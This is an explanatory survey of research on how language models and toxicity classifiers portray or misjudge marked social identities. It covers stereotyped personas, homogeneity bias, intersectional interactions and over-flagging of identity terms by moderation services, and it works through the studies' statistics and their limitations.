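People also use stereotypes when they describe someone, so *Marked Personas* compared the models with human writers. An earlier study by Kambhatla and colleagues (2022) asked Black and white Americans to describe themselves, and then to describe themselves as if they belonged to the other group. White participants who imagined being Black used the most stereotypes. *Marked Personas* gave the models the same prompt and counted words from existing lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans. These words made up a larger share of both models' descriptions than of the human ones.

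The models used only the flattering words on the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", and no generated persona contained "lazy", "criminal" or "uneducated". The human writers used a wider range, including some insulting words. GPT-3.5's white personas had more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because it called white men tall and athletic too. A fixed list therefore misses much of what distinguishes the personas, which is why the researchers used the program to find the words.

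The personas were extremely positive overall, with average scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The researchers argue that positive words can still carry stereotypes. Calling one Black woman resilient is a compliment, but describing Black women as resilient far more often than anyone else implies that hardship is normal for them and that coping with it is their job. They cite studies linking the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress and poor health. Those studies concern women who live with the expectation, so they don't show that reading such personas has the same effect.

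Some of the praise looks like an attempt to correct older stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" only for Black people. The researchers point out that speakers usually mention a trait when it is notable, so describing only women as independent suggests that independence is unusual in a woman. They suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced these words, but the company hadn't published enough about its methods for them to check.

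Flattering personas of a group also don't prove that a model has lost its negative associations with that group. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez used survey questions about how society sees various groups. Both people and models gave more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities.

### Finding the default instead of assuming it

The main limit of *Marked Personas*, which the paper acknowledges, is that its method requires deciding beforehand who is unmarked. The paper chose white people and men, partly because of earlier research on text from the web. If a model's default were an Asian woman, the method would still compare her with white people and men and report her as marked. It shows how a model describes other groups relative to a chosen default, but it can't discover the default.

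Every prompt also named an identity, even for the white men. One of these men describes pale skin that reddens in the sun, a detail the model might have left out if the prompt had asked only for a person. The comparison is therefore between two stated identities, with no unstated identity as a baseline.

A reversed version would start with an unspecified prompt, such as "Describe a person", and find the named identity whose texts are hardest to tell apart from the results. It would need:

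1. The same prompt with each identity named, including white people and men, and the same amount of text for each, because z-scores tend to grow with the amount of text.
2. A list of words to ignore, such as "white" and "Asian", which come from the prompt itself.
3. A baseline, which researchers could get by splitting the unspecified texts into two random halves and counting how many words separate them by chance.

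The default would then be the identity with the fewest distinguishing words. Sojib and colleagues' default-age lean works roughly this way, but it uses embeddings instead of word counts and covers only age.

Race would be more difficult, because naming an unmarked identity marks it. A model asked for "a white person" may write a lot about whiteness, and the result could be quite unlike the white person it describes by default. Researchers could use first names instead of labels, though it is uncertain what names show. They could also let the model choose the identity, as Amidei and colleagues did. However, their prompt made the model state every attribute, so it could reveal a frequency default but not which identities the model would have left unstated.

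Someone also has to decide which differences between texts matter, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes that decision explicit. It draws on queer theory to define a loss of diversity in terms of norms, and its framework lets the people concerned specify their own context and values. Its test with an open-ended story prompt found gender bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Sameness

Descriptions of a group can also be too similar. Psychologists have long known that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later research suggests that power explains much of this, since members of both dominant and subordinate groups tend to see the subordinate group as more uniform. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested ChatGPT for the same tendency.

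In July 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. There were 13 kinds of text, including biographies, funny stories and social media profiles. With 500 texts for each combination, they had 52,000 in total. They turned each text into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair written from the same prompt:

500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 pairs per prompt

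Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans (a difference of 1 would be large). The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and this small difference varied by race.

An effect of 0.33 is noticeable but modest. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the most similar pair of stories about African American men, both began "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and described a man who overcame stereotypes and inspired others.

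Lee and colleagues report margins of error that are too small, because their analysis treats almost 13 million pairs as separate observations even though each text appears in 499 of them. The stronger evidence is that the racial differences went in the same direction with all seven versions of the embedding measure they tried.

ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a racial minority, which explains part of the similarity among these texts. But texts about minority characters were also more alike when the researchers looked only at texts about hardship, and again when they looked only at texts about other subjects. The frequency of hardship therefore can't explain all of the similarity.

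The researchers also recognize that "white American" is an unusual phrase, since writers seldom state that someone is white. They argue that the label probably made the white texts narrower, and that the real gap could be larger. This is plausible, but they had no texts without a racial label to test it.

### Does the measure cause the sameness?

Two of the same researchers raised the main challenge to this finding. In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, Lee and Lai (2024) pointed out that an embedding model also learns from human writing. If its training text describes minorities in stereotyped ways, it might place texts about them close together regardless of their content. The similarity would then come from the embedding model, not from ChatGPT. Using several embedding models doesn't rule this out, because they could all share the bias.

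To avoid embeddings, they asked GPT-4 to fill in a blank with a word or short expression. A prompt might say that an American named Tanisha is playing a sport and ask which one. They used 18 activities, including eating, commuting and listening to music, and 15 first names for each of eight groups. GPT-4 answered each prompt 50 times per name. They measured variety with the probability of differentiation, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

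probability of differentiation = 1 − sum of p² over all answers

Here p is the share of completions that give a particular answer. If 80% of the answers were basketball and 20% were tennis, the result would be 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. Four equally common sports would give 0.75.

The results had no consistent direction. White Americans had less varied answers than another group for 8 to 10 of the activities and more varied answers for 8 to 10, depending on the comparison. Men had less varied answers than women for 9 activities and more varied answers for 8. Small changes to the prompts could reverse a result.

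This weakens the claim that models make subordinate groups more uniform in every respect, but it doesn't show that the earlier result was a measurement error, because one-word answers can't reveal that a hundred biographies share the same plot and phrasing. The averages were also very uncertain. For white and African Americans, the standardized difference was −0.86 (negative means answers for white Americans were less varied), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.02 to 0.30.

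The first study also identified groups by labels, while the second used names. When Lee and Lai switched to labels, white Americans had more varied answers than Asian Americans (5.27) and Hispanic Americans (3.95), which is consistent with the first study. But both intervals were very wide and included zero, one of them only just, so this is only weak evidence that labels produce more sameness than names. A direct test would compare the original 52,000 texts using a measure that doesn't rely on embeddings.

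Another possible cause was sampling. In *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) proposed that models have fewer likely next words when they write about marginalized groups, which makes those texts more alike. Lee (2025) rejected this idea in the revised paper, *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, after testing six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The sameness effect, still measured with embeddings, appeared in these newer models as it had in GPT-3.5, though not in every comparison. But the uncertainty of the next word hardly differed between groups, which explains why raising the temperature doesn't remove the effect. Lee recommends changing the training text or how models represent groups internally instead.

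### Queer personas

In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) studied what conversations are about, which word lists and similarity scores don't show. They tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, comparing queer identities, such as "trans woman", with non-queer ones, such as "man" or "cis man", in five settings: housing, medicine, recommendation letters, work and everyday conversation. The model spoke as the person with the stated identity in some prompts and to that person in others.

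When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B where it worked, the "man" persona was an engineer at a factory in a small Midwestern town who enjoyed the job. The "queer man" persona was a librarian at a community center that he praised for being inclusive. Neither answer is objectionable by itself, so the researchers looked for a pattern across many answers.

They tested four hypotheses: that the models bring up diversity more often for queer people, discuss identity more often, mention conflict or marginalization more often, and cover different topics overall. For the first, they counted forms of the words "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" and "fair", which were more frequent in the queer responses. For the next two, another model read each response and answered yes-or-no questions. One asked whether the text focused more on the person's gender or sexuality than on the setting. In everyday conversation,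 the share of "yes" answers differed between queer and non-queer people by this many percentage points:

| Model | Speaking as the person | Speaking to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +36 | −10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +37 | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +43 | +18 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +33 | +1 |

The models exaggerated much more when they played a queer person than when they talked to one. The gap was even wider in the work prompts, where Llama 3.1 scored +64 when it spoke as the employee and +4 when it spoke to the employee. But one of those prompts has the employee tell a human resources manager about a problem, and discrimination is an obvious choice. The everyday questions, about topics like holidays and family, are a fairer test.

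For the fourth hypothesis, a model listed the topics of each response, and the researchers compared the two sets of topics using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and highest when they have nothing in common. The difference was statistically significant in most settings. In Llama 3.3's everyday conversations, queer and non-queer people both discussed family, holidays and jobs, but the queer people also discussed acceptance, pronouns and coming out.

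The medical results resemble a problem that transgender patients call "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a doctor asks about their transition when they came in for something unrelated. Gemma's frequent topics for queer patients included pronouns and hormone therapy, while those for other patients included symptoms and appointments. A chatbot that did this with a real patient could fail to address the problem they asked about, so the way a model portrays a group could affect the help its members receive.

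A model might reasonably mention a detail that the user included. If a prompt says only that a man is queer, the user presumably wants this to matter. Some groups also face more discrimination than others, so it could be unrealistic for every group to have the same number of stories about it. Ghosal and colleagues accept the second point but reply that queer people also have ordinary conversations, and that a few themes shouldn't crowd out everything else.

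Their comparison doesn't settle the first point, because "man" is much less distinctive than "queer man" and some of the gap may come from giving the model any unusual detail at all. Comparing "queer man" with "left-handed man" or "man from Ohio" would help separate the two effects. The judge was also a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the gap.

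### Disability stories in Spanish

Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) used a better-matched comparison in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B write pairs of stories in Spanish from prompts that differed in only one detail. In one example, Ana has a work meeting and is either a blind person or a person with glasses. Both prompts describe her, so differences between the stories depend less on whether a detail was included at all.

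Their method looks for phrases as well as single words. Phrases are rarer than words, and Spanish has many word endings, so they first grouped phrases with the same content words regardless of order and ending. The Spanish for "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles that she had faced" would count as the same phrase. They then gave each group of phrases w a score:

BiasScore(w) = log(w's share of the disability stories ÷ w's share of the control stories)

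A score of zero means that a phrase is equally common in both sets. The phrase for "anyone can overcome" (3.38) was about 29 times as common in the disability stories as in the control stories, and "became an inspiration" (1.57) was about five times as common. Phrases about sharing laughter (−0.97) were about 2.6 times as common in the control stories. These ratios assume that the scores use natural logarithms.

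Unlike weighted log-odds, this score has no variance term to discount rare phrases. The researchers instead set minimum counts, from 40 for single words to 10 for phrases with four content words, and ignored scores between −0.5 and 0.5. Splitting the texts at random gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so chance alone could fairly often produce a score beyond the cutoff. The score for "anyone can overcome" is far above the cutoff, but the score for "enjoy the scenery" (−0.57) is barely beyond it.

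Finally, the program adds up the scores in each three-sentence passage about a disabled character and ranks the passages so that experts can read the most extreme ones in context. In the high-scoring example, Ana shows that anyone can reach their goals with determination and the right support, and she becomes an inspiration to many. In the low-scoring example, Juan rolls through a park in his wheelchair, enjoys the view and passes families and couples. So the model could write about a disabled character having an ordinary afternoon, and experts can use the ranking to find good portrayals as well as bad ones.

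The score doesn't show that a phrase is harmful. "Inclusive and accessible" was also typical of the disability stories, and accessibility matters to many disabled people. The researchers filter out expected terms such as "cane" and "sign language" and leave the judgment of harm to experts. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) instead compares generated portrayals with Reddit posts in which disabled users introduce themselves. It warns against "positive idealization", in which a group appears only through flattering traits and its members lose their individuality. The comparison can reveal what the flattering stories leave out, although these Reddit users may not be typical of disabled people.

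### Labels and names in newer models

Later models still produce the patterns from 2023. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeated the marked-words analysis and found the same four kinds of stereotype. Black personas were resilient, personas of color talked about heritage and culture, Middle Eastern personas were religious, and non-binary personas focused on gender. The label "older adult" has a similar effect on more recent models, as Sojib and colleagues' stories showed.

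However, the text also depends on how the prompt conveys the identity. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, personas were consistently less likely to include words about resilience or heritage when the prompt used a name instead of a label, took the form of an interview, or did both.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found a similar effect in a word-association test. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds. All the models linked its words to names that suggest a migration background, and standard Dutch words to other names. The effect was strongest in newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. When the prompt named the ethnic categories and language varieties, the scores rose further, and for the larger models they approached the maximum of 1.

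Some of this association is accurate, since Straattaal has roots in immigrant communities. But a score near the maximum means the model matched words to names almost entirely by ethnicity, even though some people with a migration background speak standard Dutch and some people without one speak Straattaal. The test measures associations between words and names, so it doesn't show that these models would write stereotyped stories.

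Names are not necessarily a remedy either. A name conveys an identity less clearly than a label, and a model may write fewer stereotypes about a character called Jamal partly because it gives his background less weight. That would improve some stories, because he could have an ordinary job and ordinary problems, but in others he might differ from the default character only in his name.

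## What happens when several identities are combined?

A name like Jamal suggests a gender as well as a race, but most of the comparisons so far changed one identity at a time. Lorde warned against treating a single difference as the whole of oppression. Her warning raises the empirical question of whether researchers can predict how a model portrays Black women from how it portrays women and how it portrays Black people.

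### Additive and non-additive effects

Suppose a researcher scores how competent the characters in a model's stories seem, and gets these averages (invented figures):

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 70 |
| Black | 74 | ? |

White women score 10 points lower than white men, and Black men score 6 points lower. The effects are additive if Black women lose both amounts and nothing more:

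additive prediction = white women + Black men − white men = 70 + 74 − 80 = 64

The interaction is the actual score minus this prediction. If Black women scored 58, the interaction would be −6, meaning the combination does harm that the separate effects of race and gender don't explain. If they scored 71, it would be +7, which is also non-additive but in their favor.

A score of 64 is lower than the scores of both white women and Black men, so a lower score for Black women than for either group isn't evidence of an interaction. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits use this weaker test. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience exceeds the sum of racism and sexism, so the sum is the right comparison.

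Whether race and gender interact can also depend on whether their effects are measured by subtraction or by ratio. Suppose 40% of white men in a model's stories are leaders, compared with 20% of white women and 20% of Black men. Subtracting 20 points twice predicts that no Black women will be leaders, while halving twice predicts 10%. If the actual figure is 10%, there is an interaction on the subtractive scale but not on the ratio scale.

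An additive result wouldn't refute Lorde or Crenshaw. Two separate penalties can still leave Black women worst off, and a score can miss stereotypes that apply only to them.

### Intersectional invisibility

In *Intersectional Invisibility* (2008), the psychologists Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach argued that societies treat men, the dominant ethnic group and heterosexuals as typical people, even within marginalized groups. People asked to picture a Black person tend to think of a man, and people asked to picture a woman tend to think of a white woman. Black women match neither image, so people overlook them. This account differs from the view that disadvantages simply accumulate, which predicts that people with several subordinate identities will fare worst on every measure.

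This hypothesis predicts absence more than hostility. It even allows for some advantages, because a person seen as atypical of a group may escape some of the prejudice against it. Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach illustrate the idea with examples from history, culture, politics and law, which show that it is useful but don't test it systematically.

A laboratory study offers some support. In *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes*, 249 children and adults sorted photographs of faces by gender as quickly as they could. They were slower to categorize Black women as women than they were to categorize white or Asian women as women. But the study used only four photographs for each combination of race and gender, so the particular faces may have affected the result.

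The natural test for invisibility in a language model is to ask for "a woman" and count how many are Black, then ask for "a Black person" and count how many are women. If half of a model's characters were women and 12% were Black, 6% would be Black women if the two traits were independent. Invisibility would mean a lower share, even if the stories about Black women were flattering. Most studies of combined identities name both identities in the prompt, which makes it harder for the model to leave them out, so these studies can test accumulation but provide little evidence about invisibility.

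The 2023 stories by Shieh and colleagues don't fit either account neatly. In the stories about school, Asian women were usually the stronger character and Asian men the weaker one, which is the opposite of what accumulation predicts. The pattern changed in the stories about work.

### Sentiment in early models

*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of four versions of GPT-2 and four of GPT-Neo, an open-source model, all far weaker than current models. Its 280 prompts combined gender, religion and disability, as in "An autistic Muslim man", though some left out religion or disability. Each model continued each prompt 100 times, and a classifier scored the sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

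Single terms largely predicted the scores of combinations, although the researchers had expected them to fail often. Of the 216 prompts that filled all three categories, 19 (8.8%) scored significantly lower than each of their terms did on average. Only two, "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman", also scored lower than every pair of their terms.

Even the 19 are mostly consistent with addition. With three categories, the prediction is:

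additive prediction = gender average + disability average + religion average − 2 × overall average

For "A disabled Muslim man", this gives 0.22 + 0.22 + 0.21 − 0.56 = 0.09, and the actual score was 0.10. For "A blind Hindu woman", it gives 0.22, but the actual score was 0.16, the largest gap among the 19 prompts. On average, the 19 prompts scored only 0.02 below the prediction. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the researchers chose these prompts for their low scores.

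The ranking of identities also depended on the wording. In the smallest GPT-2 model, prompts about men scored lowest of the four gender terms. When Magee and colleagues added "Once upon a time" to the start of the prompts, those about men scored highest. An interaction found with one wording may therefore disappear with another.

### Agency in biographies, reviews and letters

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) looks at agency instead of sentiment. Agentic language describes people who lead, achieve and take the initiative, while communal language describes people who help and care for others. Both can be complimentary, but an employer may prefer a candidate described as a leader to one described as a helper.

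Wan and Chang's benchmark, the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 600 for reviews of professors and 2,400 for reference letters. Each prompt states a person's race and gender and gives a matching first name. They tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained a classifier to label sentences as agentic or communal, and it was right 92% of the time. Each group's score is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones.

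GPT-3.5's reference letters had these scores:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 19.75 | 10.24 |
| Black | 13.49 | 4.67 |
| Hispanic | 15.27 | 5.98 |
| Asian | 14.87 | 5.19 |

Black women had the lowest score, 4.67, as expected if disadvantages accumulate. Adding the separate effects of race and gender predicts a slightly lower score, 10.24 + 13.49 − 19.75 = 3.98, so those effects account for all of Black women's disadvantage in these letters.

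Black women didn't always have the lowest score. There are nine combinations of model and type of text, and they were lowest in five of these and Hispanic women in the other four. The interactions for the two groups, calculated from Wan and Chang's results, also differ:

| Model and text | Black women | Hispanic women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | +4.8 | −4.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | +3.2 | −5.2 |
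| GPT-3.5, letters | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Mistral, biographies | +3.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral, reviews | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Mistral, letters | +7.6 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3, biographies | −0.1 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3, reviews | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3, letters | +1.7 | −4.2 |

Black women scored above the additive prediction in six of the nine cases, while Hispanic women scored below it in seven. This means the gap between men and women was usually smaller among Black people than among white people, and usually larger among Hispanic people. The scores come without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

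Wan and Chang conclude that intersectional bias is much larger than gender or racial bias, based on the variance of the scores across groups. But addition alone would make this variance larger. When two effects don't interact:

variance across combined groups = variance due to gender + variance due to race

In GPT-3.5's letters, gender accounts for 21.7 of the total variance of 26.9 across the eight groups, and race accounts for 5.1, so the interaction between them contributes almost nothing. Across all nine cases, the separate effects of gender and race together account for at least 88% of the variance.

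The clearest interaction appeared when Wan and Chang tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence that told the model to show no bias in language agency across gender or race. In GPT-3.5's biographies, the gap between white men and white women fell from 8.2 to 1.2 points, but the gap between Black men and Black women rose from 3.4 to 18.7. The overall gender gap fell from 8.5 to 7.3, so an evaluator who checked only gender would have reported a small improvement, much as the court in the General Motors case saw no sex discrimination because the company had employed white women.

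### Personas with several identities

*Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study asked each model five questions about subjects such as leadership and careers, with and without a persona. Three personas were marginalized: a disabled Black woman in corporate America, a gay teacher in a rural school and an elderly immigrant woman with a small business. The other three, which the study calls structurally advantaged, were an unemployed man from a poor rural background, a conservative immigrant father and a young male gamer.

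The researchers used embedding-based tests to measure how strongly each answer linked social groups with traits such as leadership, then subtracted the score for answers given without a persona. All 75 results for the marginalized personas were negative, and all 75 for the others were positive. These results are hard to interpret because the paper describes positive scores as stereotypical in one place and anti-stereotypical in another. The paper also uses an unemployed man from a poor background as an example of advantage, which is odd.

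The study also can't show whether identities interact, since it has no persona who is only Black, only disabled or only a woman. Testing the first persona properly would take eight versions: one with none of the three identities, three with one, three with two and one with all three. Arimanda and colleagues call their set of test sentences a proof of concept, and the persona test is one too.

### A direct test for interactions

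Rahul and colleagues designed an audit that includes the missing comparisons. They created 10,000 imaginary Indian people and varied six attributes nearly independently: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. Language models then answered up to 82 questionnaire items about each person.

Measuring several traits at once makes the usual test even less reliable. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman will be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from a Hindu man. This is farther than either effect alone, so the usual test gives a false positive for an interaction. Opposite effects can also cancel out and hide a real interaction.

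The researchers instead predicted each person's answers by adding up six separate effects, one for each attribute. They measured how far the average answers for each pair of identities, such as Muslim and female, were from the prediction. To check the method, they built 150 artificial datasets without interactions. The usual test wrongly flagged an average of 66 out of 738 pairs per dataset, and the new one flagged 0.09. When they added artificial interactions, the new test detected 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual test, even after the researchers improved its statistics.

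In real answers from 13 open models, the new test flagged an average of 3.0% of the 738 pairs, or about 22. The usual test flagged 7.1%, or about 52, including only about nine of the pairs the new test flagged. The largest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. A follow-up that changed only a person's identities confirmed this and also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models.

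This is strong evidence that most combined effects in these answers are additive, with a few real exceptions. The method is less reliable for answers on a rating scale, because rounding can create false interactions. It flagged at least one false pair in 20% of the artificial datasets with such answers. The direction of the real interactions also depended on the prompt's wording. The audit measured what models attribute to people, and those attributions aren't necessarily harmful.

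Results on other tasks are mixed. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of explanations written for Indian and American students, reports that GPT-4o-mini's gaps between groups were larger than the separate effects of the attributes predicted. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found a nearly additive pattern in GPT-4o, but in Claude, race made a difference of 18.0 percentage points for men and 11.3 for women. The larger effect for men fits Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach's suggestion that women can escape some of the prejudice against their racial group, although one result on one task is weak support.

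### When one identity disappears

A model may also respond to only one of the identities in a prompt. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models to predict how people with one, two or three stated identities would answer survey questions. They compared the predictions with real answers from 15 Pew Research Center surveys.

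The study used each model's errors to trace which identities affected its predictions. A model makes characteristic errors about Black people and different ones about Republicans. If both identities affect its predictions for Black Republicans, its errors there should resemble the sum of the two sets of errors. If only one identity does, they should resemble the errors for that identity alone. A single identity explained the errors better than the sum in 75% to 81% of cases, including 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5.

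Chance can produce part of this result, because the comparison always uses the better of the two single identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore created artificial cases in which they knew the answer. A single identity won 40.3% of the time when the effects were truly additive and 84.3% when only one identity mattered. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%:

collapse index = (78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) ≈ 0.87

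On this scale, 0 means both identities contribute fully and 1 means only one does. Telling GPT-4o-mini to consider both identities or to reason step by step made no difference.

Combined identities had close to additive effects on real people's opinions. Black Republicans' opinions, for example, would differ from the average American's by roughly the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans. The identity that the models kept in their predictions was the one with more influence on real opinions only 53% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. The models tended to drop race and religion, although these had the strongest effects on real opinions.

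Magee and colleagues had seen something similar in generated sentences. Common topics in the text about "A blind Muslim man" included police, attacks and mosques, but not blindness. The text about "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia" was mostly medical. So a combined score can look additive even when the text is almost entirely about one of the identities.

These results show that naming an identity in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer. They don't show that models always ignore race. Naming a race changed the words a great deal in the persona studies, which set a different task from predicting survey answers. The surveys were also all American and from 2017 to 2021.

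### The counting problem

Lorde's norm has seven attributes. Even if each has only two values, such as Christian or not Christian, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. One is the norm itself, seven differ from it in one attribute, and 21 differ in two. Allowing for several races, genders and religions makes the number much larger.

Many of these combinations are rare. Suppose that one of them makes up 0.5% of a model's characters, close to the 0.6% of American adults who would fit the norm if its attributes were independent. The chance that n characters include no one of this type is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05:

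n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

So it takes about 600 outputs to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one case. A set of 198 stories, the number without a stated age in Sojib and colleagues' study, would contain none 37% of the time. Measuring the share takes more data. 600 outputs would contain three cases on average and usually between one and six, so researchers could easily confuse a share of 0.5% with one of 0.25% or 1%. Estimating the share to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 3,000 outputs.

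Most stories also don't reveal all seven attributes. If a reader could determine each attribute in half of the stories, independently of the others, only one story in 128 would reveal all seven. Researchers would then need about 77,000 stories to get 600 usable ones.

Researchers can get as many examples of each combination as they like by naming the identities in the prompt. But this shows how a model describes people, not whom it writes about by default. Interactions between identities are also harder to measure than their separate effects. With equal numbers of texts in each cell of a two-by-two table, the margin of error for the interaction is twice that for the average effect of gender. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the gender effect therefore takes four times as many texts, and detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

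If effects are mostly additive, as the results from LABE and the Indian audit suggest, researchers don't have to test all 128 combinations. They can predict every combination from eight numbers: a baseline and one effect for each attribute. Adding an interaction for each of the 21 pairs of attributes brings the total to 29. Researchers could still miss effects that appear only when three or more identities combine, such as the low scores for "A blind Hindu woman", but these seem uncommon.

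This shortcut works for scores but not for estimating how often a complete combination appears. If 80% of a model's characters had each of Lorde's seven attributes, the share with all seven could be anywhere from zero to 80%, because the characters missing one attribute may or may not be the same ones missing another. Except in extreme cases, showing that a model defaults to the full norm therefore requires counting the characters that have every attribute. In Amidei and colleagues' persona study, Llama 3.2 3B made every persona a white heterosexual man and 76.3% of them Christian, so 76.3% had all four attributes. For GPT-4o in the same study, the share with all four could be anywhere from zero to 12.9%.

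## How do classifiers and safety filters treat marked identities?

Companies also use language technology to judge text written by people or models. A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. Developers of language models use similar classifiers as safety filters, and they train the models to refuse some requests. All of these systems can mistake a harmless sentence for a harmful one because it mentions an identity. This affects people with unmarked identities less, because hardly anyone states those identities.

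### How an identity word becomes a warning sign

Developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. The classifier gives weight to words that are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training comments are toxic (the figures in this example are invented). "Gay" appears in 30 toxic comments, often as an insult, and in 27 harmless ones. "Straight" appears in 4 toxic comments and 36 harmless ones. If a very simple classifier looked only at the identity word, a sentence's score would be the toxic share of the training comments that contain that word:

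- "I am a gay man": 30 ÷ (30 + 27) ≈ 0.53
- "I am a straight man": 4 ÷ (4 + 36) = 0.10

A website that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would remove the gay man's sentence and keep the straight man's. The classifier has no rule against gay people, but it learned a real pattern from comments that use "gay" as an insult and applies it to a gay man introducing himself.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", because some identity terms appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments. To correct this, they added harmless comments containing those terms to the training data. In the example above, 243 more harmless comments with "gay" would lower its score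 to 30 ÷ 300, or 0.10.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, proposed weighting the existing comments differently instead. In the example, each harmless comment with "gay" would count ten times as much as each toxic one. This method requires a list of identity terms but no new comments, and it doesn't help with terms missing from the list.

Classifiers that process whole sentences had the same problem. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective toxicity classifier, reported in conference slides that a naively trained model gave an ordinary announcement, *The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today*, a toxicity score of 0.82 out of 1. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes research in which a classifier built on BERT, a language model that takes context into account, also gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around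 them.

The labels in the training data can also be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that people labeling several widely used collections of tweets tended to rate those with features of African American English as more toxic, which the researchers attribute to insensitivity to differences in dialect. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because new labels could repeat the mistake. The researchers proposed prompting labelers to consider a tweet's dialect or its author's race.

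### Moderation systems since 2024

These problems were well known by the time Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. They sent over five million queries between March and August 2024. In one test, they swapped an identity term for its dominant counterpart and left the rest of the sentence alone:

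fairness score = hate score with the dominant term − hate score with the marginalized term

A negative result means the marginalized term raised the hate score. For "gay", the average result was −0.24. A sentence that scored 0.30 with the dominant term would score 0.54 with "gay", which could be enough for a website to remove it. LGBTQIA+ terms had the most negative results overall, and every service showed this bias. The effect was small for terms referring to women and Black people. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white", so the services didn't penalize every marked identity.

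In one of the test datasets, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral term for a marginalized group were labeled as hate speech, which may explain why the bias persists. A developer who trained a classifier on such data without correcting for this would get much the same result as in the invented example.

The swap test and the error counts sometimes gave different results. Google's service labeled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the statements were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. But the swap test didn't show an equally extreme bias against the groups the service over-flagged. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in the statements may have caused some of the errors. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in the swap test, yet "gay", "Muslim" and "Chinese" were still among the words that contributed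 most to its false alarms.

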